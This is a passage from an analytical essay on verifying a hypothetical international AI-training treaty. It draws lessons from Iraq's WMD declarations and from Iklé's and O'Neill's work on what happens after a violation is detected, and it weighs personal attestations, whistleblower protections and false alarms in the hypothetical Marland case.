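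### Resolution 1441 and the December declaration

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The resolution found Iraq already in material breach of its obligations and demanded a complete new declaration within 30 days.

Paragraph 4 of the resolution said that false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration, together with a failure to comply and cooperate, would be a further material breach, which the Council would then meet to consider. The resolution did not say that a false statement had to be deliberate. It also recalled earlier warnings of "serious consequences."

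Read literally, the word "and" meant that a false declaration was not by itself a further breach. On 7 December, a day before the deadline, the American Justice Department's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002) concluded that "and" here meant "or." The opinion, which John Yoo wrote for the vice president's lawyer, argued that under the literal reading Iraq could submit an honest declaration, attack the inspectors and still avoid a further breach.

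That is a good reason to treat a failure to cooperate as a breach by itself, but a weaker reason to treat a false statement as one. The United Nations press release *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) gave the opinion better support by stating that any false statement or omission would count as a breach, but the Council had not voted on the press release. Yoo might have been able to argue more simply that a knowingly false declaration would already be a failure to comply, because the resolution ordered Iraq to submit an accurate one.

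The press release also records disagreement about the consequences of a breach. France was satisfied that the text did not authorise force automatically, while China and Russia insisted that only the inspectors could report violations. The Justice Department believed that the American president could decide for himself whether Iraq was in material breach.

On 7 December, Iraq issued a declaration of about 12,000 pages in which it maintained that it had no banned weapons. On 19 December, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said that the declaration's omissions were another material breach. The State Department's examples of omissions included mobile factories for biological weapons.

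Those factories did not exist. Almost all the American information about them came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's report on American intelligence, describes how analysts accepted his stories because they fit what the analysts already believed. Iraq was therefore accused of lying for leaving out something it did not have. A rule that punishes omissions can fail in this way whenever the accuser is wrong about what should have been included.

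The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Saddam had stocks of banned weapons that year, though it could not rule out a few of no military significance. *Case Study* reports that the group also found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. But Iraq had violated the limits on missile range, since its Al Samud II had flown 183 kilometres in tests. Inspectors were already having the missiles destroyed when the war began.

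Saddam still hoped to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, as *Regime Strategic Intent* concludes. During the American bombing of December 1998, he signed a secret resolution cancelling Iraq's acceptance of every UN demand since the Gulf War. Only three copies existed, and two of the officials who knew about it said no action followed. An investigator who obtained a copy in 2002 would have had proof of bad faith, but might well have mistaken it for proof that Iraq had weapons.

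### How old lies became evidence of new weapons

American analysts reached their mistaken conclusion partly because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the Gulf War and were determined not to be fooled again. In 1999 they told Congress that they had no direct evidence that Iraq had done new weapons work since the inspectors left, but that it was likely to have done so "given its past behavior". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq* quotes this assessment and describes how official statements became far more certain in 2002 with no apparent new evidence to justify the change.

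*Case Study* considers the analysts' suspicion of Iraq reasonable, given that Saddam had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before. The problem was that their hypothesis became a presumption. Analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons, and some treated evidence against their view as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them.

For example, most American agencies thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called Iraq's explanation a cover story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

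Investigators learn nothing from a denial that a guilty government and an innocent one would both make. Guilty governments probably obstruct inspections more often than innocent ones, so obstruction is some evidence of guilt, but its strength depends on how often innocent governments obstruct too. Suppose analysts start with even odds that Iraq has weapons, and expect it to obstruct inspections 90% of the time if it does. Obstruction then raises the probability of weapons to 90% if they think an innocent Iraq would obstruct 10% of the time, but only to about 53% if they think it would obstruct 80% of the time.

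The second figure seems closer to the truth, because Iraq had many other things to hide. Witnesses told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam feared inspectors would help American aircraft locate him, that the security services hid papers about human rights abuses and Saddam's family, and that the military industries hid illegal purchases of conventional arms. In 1998 Iraqi officials snatched back an air force document from an inspector. It showed that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared, which suggested that the missing bombs might still exist. The head of the monitoring directorate said that the government took the document back because it feared lawsuits from Iran, whose soldiers and civilians those weapons had killed.

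The UN inspectors were more careful about this than Washington. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, explained in a paper that most of the unresolved questions were open because Iraq had supplied no convincing evidence, and few because the evidence contradicted Iraq's account. Its chairman, Hans Blix, warned the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion" that unaccounted-for weapons existed, though he did not rule it out. For example, Iraq had declared that it made 8,500 litres of anthrax, and UNSCOM had calculated that it could have made about 24,000. Iraq had failed to prove that it made no more than it declared, but President Bush spoke of a massive stockpile.

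The Security Council reasonably put the burden of proof on Iraq. UNSCOM pointed out in its 1999 report that Iraq controlled the most important information, so making inspectors prove that weapons remained would invite serious errors. That burden settles whether Iraq had shown that it was complying, but it does not make weapons any more likely to exist. A verifier could similarly find that Marland has failed to account for 640 chips without believing that Marland is training a model on them.

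Iraqi insiders were also confused. The minister for military industry, Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, recalled that in 2001 Saddam asked him whether he had any programmes that Saddam didn't know about. Huwaysh said no and wondered whether it was a test. When Saddam told his ministers in 2002 that Iraq had nothing for inspectors to find, Huwaysh began to suspect that it had something, because he could not see why the Americans would be so confident without irrefutable information. If a treaty had required his signature, he could have honestly denied knowing of any weapons without being sure that Iraq had none.

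Proving that a state lied can also discourage it from telling the truth later. Iraq was more honest in its admissions of 1995 and 1996 than in any earlier declaration, but those admissions convinced UNSCOM that it needed more aggressive inspections. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq learned to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny, longer sanctions and the threat of war. Marland would face a similar choice if it regretted the run and considered confessing. It would be more likely to confess if the treaty set the consequences in advance, such as two years of extra inspections, and let its attestations count again afterward.

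## Who would use the evidence, and whether it is separate from deterrence

According to the sixth step of the argument, investigators who find Tern's run can prove more about Marland's part in it than they could without the attestation rule. Even if that is true, the proof matters only if somebody can use it. And if other governments would use it to hurt Marland, the rule starts to look like a deterrent, when the argument was supposed to work without one.

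### The dilemma

If proof of the order to lie would bring sanctions on Marland, a ministry that foresees them has a reason not to order the run. The rule then deters to some degree, and it is misleading to offer evidence as an alternative to deterrence. If the proof would change nothing for Marland, the ministry can ignore it, but it is hard to see why anyone should bother to collect it.

The first half of the dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because a rule that fails to deter the signer can still deter the state a little. The penalty for a false signature was meant to deter Dahl, and it fails because Marland controls the prosecutors. Sanctions, however, fall on Marland itself, which does not control the governments that impose them.

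The attestation rule could even deter cheating without producing any evidence. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), an American report on short-notice inspections, says verification deters cheating both by changing the chance of detection and by changing what cheating is worth to the cheater. To get around the attestation rule, Marland has to hide the run from Dahl, forge timesheets or find engineers outside Tern, and each makes the run slower or more expensive.

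How much the evidence itself deters Marland's leaders depends on how likely they think it is and how soon they expect it. Suppose the secret model is worth 20 to them, in any unit, and Marland would eventually lose 100 if the order to lie were proved. They think the rule raises the chance of such proof by 10 percentage points, and that the proof would take ten years to appear. If they halve the weight they give a loss for every five years until it occurs, the rule adds 100 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the expected loss from cheating. That would stop only a government that was already close to undecided. A leader who expects to be out of office by then may ignore the loss, but Marland would still lose the full 100 if the proof appeared.

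So evidence can matter a great deal after a breach even if it barely influenced the decision to breach. This is the better reply to the dilemma, but it shows only that evidence can be worth having when deterrence has failed. Evidence and deterrence are still not separate, because any foreseeable bad consequence deters somebody.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in a 1961 article what should happen after a violation is detected. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will probably not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered four such consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the position that would have existed without a treaty, and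 measures that go further.

Iklé did not expect much from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Threatening only to restore the situation before the violation is also weak. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains that a cheater can then expect to be no worse off if caught, and better off if not. Iklé had more faith in punishment that left the cheater worse off than before. He thought a violation should change how the injured parties saw the violator, by removing their doubts about whether it was hostile.

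A forced lie is most relevant to that last step. If Tern deceived its own government, Marland's rivals have little reason to think worse of Marland's leaders and may settle for extra inspections. But if the government ordered Tern to lie, the rivals have a reason to stop trusting Marland's word on other matters too.

But fewer punishments make sense under an AI treaty. Iklé wanted the injured states to show that they would spend more on arms and risk a faster arms race. If the parties capped training runs because, like Scher and colleagues, they think large ones endanger everybody, punishing Marland with a bigger run would create the same danger. The injured states would have to rely more on measures such as trade sanctions and cutting off Marland's supply of chips.

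### What other governments could do with the proof

Marland's main rival has to decide whether to stay in the treaty. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that Marland's government was complicit, either by ordering the run or by hiding it. If the rival stays, it loses 10 if the government was complicit, because Marland will probably cheat again, and nothing if Tern deceived everyone. If it leaves, it loses 6 in either case, because the race resumes. The rival stays, because its expected loss from staying is 5.

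Suppose investigators have a 20% chance of finding the order to lie if Marland was complicit. One time in ten, the rival sees the order, leaves, and loses 6 instead of 10. The evidence is therefore worth 0.4 to the rival on average, even if Marland's leaders never thought about the risk of being found out. But if the rival would lose only 4 by leaving, it leaves whether or not anyone finds an order, and the evidence is worth nothing for this decision. The evidence is most useful to governments that would otherwise give Marland the benefit of the doubt.

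The rival could also stay in the treaty and respond in kind, perhaps with one training run of the same size. It would again want to know whether it was responding to a government's policy or one company's crime.

Sanctions need several governments to agree, and Roberts says this was hard to achieve in earlier cases. The Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, and some allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. Roberts adds that other governments may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to impose penalties.

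Ifft also asks how a small country such as Bolivia is supposed to judge technical claims about Iran. Many small countries rely on an international body, and Ifft thinks that since the Iraq war most of the world finds such a body more credible than any single government. Personal attestations might help because a diplomat who can't interpret chip logs can still read Dahl's statement beside a message telling Dahl to sign it, particularly if the treaty body has held the statement since March.

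Even clear proof won't give every government a motive to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's, because those violations did not threaten them. A secret AI model might threaten more countries at once, but a government that depends on Marland for trade could accept the proof and do nothing.

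A later government in Marland may be the most realistic user. In 2001, Roberts found few examples of anyone restoring compliance with an arms treaty except after a change of regime, as in Russia. A new government would want to know who ordered the run, which officials it could keep and whether copies of the model still existed. Dated signatures would identify the people to ask. They would also help the government distinguish those who gave the order from those who obeyed it, which matters if it wants to prosecute the first group and get testimony from the second.

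### A better system can leave more doubt

Step 6 compares investigators who have the rule with investigators who don't, and assumes the violation is the same in both cases. But Marland knows about the rule and can change its plans. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, calls it myopic to ignore such reactions.

O'Neill was answering American officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible. In his model, an inspected state decides whether to cheat, then an observer sees imperfect evidence and decides whether to accuse it. In his main example, the observer gets 1 if the state complies and faces no accusation, 0 if it accuses the state, and −1 if it misses a violation. The state gets 0 for complying and −1 if it cheats and the observer accuses it. Cheating without being accused is worth between 0 and 1 to the state, and only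 the state knows how much.

O'Neill compared two tests, each of which simply signals "guilty" or "innocent", and calculated each side's best strategy.

| | Original test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if the state cheated | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of a "guilty" signal if it complied | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that it cheated, after a "guilty" signal | 63% | 50% |
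| Chance that it cheated, after an "innocent" signal | 50% | 3% |
| Observer's expected benefit | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The better test catches more cheaters, wrongly flags fewer compliant states, and cuts cheating by more than three quarters, yet a "guilty" signal from it leaves the observer completely unsure whether the state cheated. Few states would cheat against such a good test, so a larger share of its alarms are false, and the observer knows this.

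All the deterrence in this example comes from the −1 that a cheater suffers when the observer accuses it. If that loss were zero, every state with anything to gain would cheat, no matter how accurate the test was. This illustrates the first half of the dilemma, that the test deters only because somebody acts on its results.

The model also suggests that an attestation rule that deters well will produce less convincing evidence. O'Neill shows that when states stand to lose more by cheating, they cheat less, and the observer should demand more evidence before accusing them. If investigators received a message ordering Dahl to lie, Marland would ask why any government would take such a risk with witnesses and inspectors present. Investigators would have to take that defence more seriously the better the rule worked.

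In another of O'Neill's examples, a better test increases cheating from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new test is especially good at avoiding false alarms, so the observer becomes more cautious about accusing, and the inspected state exploits that caution. Both sides still prefer the new test. Something similar could happen with the attestation rule. Once treaty bodies expect a guilty government to have ordered a lie, they may hesitate to blame a government when they find no such order. Marland would then have even more reason to keep Dahl ignorant.

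In O'Neill's model, the observer sees all the evidence before deciding, and the accusation takes effect at once. Evidence of a forced lie may not arrive for years, so the model probably makes the rule look more effective than it would be.

### Proof that arrives too late

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) defines early detection as detection before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage in AI. Daley (2026) applies a similar standard in *Proving the Negative*, writing that a verifier has "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after the state has trained and copied the model.

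Records of an order to lie fail this test badly. In the Soviet, Iranian and Syrian cases, they took years to surface, if they surfaced at all. In that much time, Marland could use its model to spy or to help build a more powerful one. Destroying the original files might then achieve nothing, because Marland could have hidden copies.

The run could also be much shorter than three months. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, which discusses a proposed deal between the United States and China, cites a median estimate that a secret project might have computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for detection. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, that many chips could in principle do all of Tern's calculations in about an hour, in which case a quarterly signature would always come after the run.

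How useful late proof is depends on who uses it. A rival deciding whether to stay in the treaty needs proof within weeks or months. Sanctions might still make sense after several years if the same leaders are in power. A new government could use the proof after decades.

More frequent signatures would help with slower runs. If Dahl had to sign every month, the ministry would have needed Dahl to lie for the first time at the end of January, when most of the run was still ahead. Dahl's statement also covers plans, so a signer who learned of a project early could warn the verifier before it started. But the warning has to come from Dahl, because the verifier still couldn't get a message in the ministry's files.

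Daley also wants the parties to agree on the consequences in advance, for example extra inspections followed by the suspension of market access. That would save time once the parties had proof. It would also strengthen the evidence as a deterrent, because Marland could more easily foresee the consequences.

### What the rule costs

The signers are most at risk. In Marland, Dahl must either make a false statement to an international body or defy a ministry that can imprison people. The drafters could not call this an unforeseen side effect, because the argument depends on someone being in that position.

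They could at least remove one of the two threats by exempting signers from punishment when the state ordered the lie. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, since Marland was never going to prosecute Dahl for obeying. But an officer who had lied for the company alone would then have a reason to blame the ministry. Signers would therefore need evidence to support their claim that the state ordered the lie, and Dahl might not have any.

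The rule also gives governments a reason to keep compliance officers ignorant. Even when no state is cheating, an officer who sees few records is less likely to catch an engineer's mistake or a company's own breach.

Some governments may refuse the treaty, or insist on exempting the places where signers would matter most. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. An AI treaty could similarly exempt military laboratories. Daley describes a vicious cycle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions increase doubt about compliance, and opponents use that doubt to demand more access. A duty to search company records and talk to foreign inspectors could easily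 worsen this cycle.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose five people at each of 20 companies sign an attestation four times a year, for a total of 400 a year. If 1% of the honest ones look suspicious because of a late form or a confused answer, the verifier gets four false alarms a year. If a state forces one false attestation every five years, and half of these raise an alarm, the verifier gets one real alarm per decade and about 40 false ones.

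The first response to an alarm therefore has to involve little effort or disruption. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first request clarification, then investigate the site or people concerned more closely, and then carry out more intrusive checks than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that a state switch off some of its AI computing during the investigation. A single odd attestation would rarely justify going beyond the first two steps.

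### How to write the rule

Dahl's one-sentence statement would often produce no useful evidence. A rule meant to produce evidence would need at least six features.

| Feature | Problem it addresses | Cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named signers with access to records | A signer who knows nothing can honestly sign | More people see company and military secrets | Appointing loyalists, or using a separate site |
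| Specific factual questions | Vague wording allows statements that are literally true | More honest mistakes, and regular updates as methods change | Arranging the work so that the literal answer is true |
| A duty to inquire | The state can hide the run from the signer | Staff time, and disputes over secret files | Forged logs, or blanket claims of secrecy |
| Private contact with the verifier | Signers cannot safely report pressure | An opportunity for foreign spying | Coaching, surveillance and threats to families |
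| Copies held abroad | The state can alter or destroy records later | The copies may leak | Depositing false records from the start |
| Protection for those who later tell the truth | People who have lied have a reason to stay silent | Some guilty people escape punishment | Travel bans and false defectors |

The signers should include people who assign computing time and staff, because they are likely to notice missing engineers. The verifier could also choose some signers by lot from the staff list shortly before each deadline. Marland would then have less time to prepare them and could not rely on one loyal officer. But employees who never chose a compliance job would face the same danger as Dahl.

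The questions should cover facts that somebody can check, such as which employees are on loan to the government and whether any official has discussed the attestation with the signer. In Marland the true answer to the second question is yes. If Dahl answered no, a travel claim or phone record from the official's visit would prove that answer false, even if nobody could yet prove the run took place. The treaty could also ban officials from contacting signers except through a channel the verifier can inspect, so that a secret visit would be a breach whatever the official said.

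A duty to inquire also depends on the verifier following up the refusals a signer lists. *Article X*, a draft treaty provision, would require a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours once the treaty body calls a challenge inspection. But a majority of the Executive Council must first approve the inspection, so a refusal on Dahl's list would lead to one only if enough governments thought it suspicious.

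Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly meet the verifier in private, in a building that the verifier has secured. Every visit lasts the same time, so Marland can't identify an informant by the length of a meeting. The two sides agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask, and employees can report it at home if an inspector pries into trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews in neutral places and guarantee the interviewees' safety. Marland can still threaten relatives who stay behind, and Scher warns that governments could misuse verification measures for political repression. For example, a state might treat contact with foreign inspectors as a sign of disloyalty.

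Copies held abroad would let the verifier check whatever Marland produced later, as the whistleblower's copy did in the Moscow case. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code as one option for later audits. Every company would have to deposit its copies on a fixed schedule, because a special request would warn the ministry that the verifier was suspicious. These measures would not help if the secret project kept its records somewhere else.

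*Article X* promises whistleblowers asylum, protects their families, and makes mistreating them a violation of the treaty. It has no specific clause for a whistleblower who earlier signed a false statement. The drafters could add one, with more generous terms for early confessions, since leniency programs for cartels suggest that rewarding the first to confess can work.

Money could help too. Scher points to the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty might collect no fines, so the parties would need to set up a fund. Baker and colleagues would pay only when independent evidence confirmed an allegation, to discourage invented ones. Marland could still send a false defector with a story that was sure to be disproved, hoping to make the verifier slower to believe Dahl.
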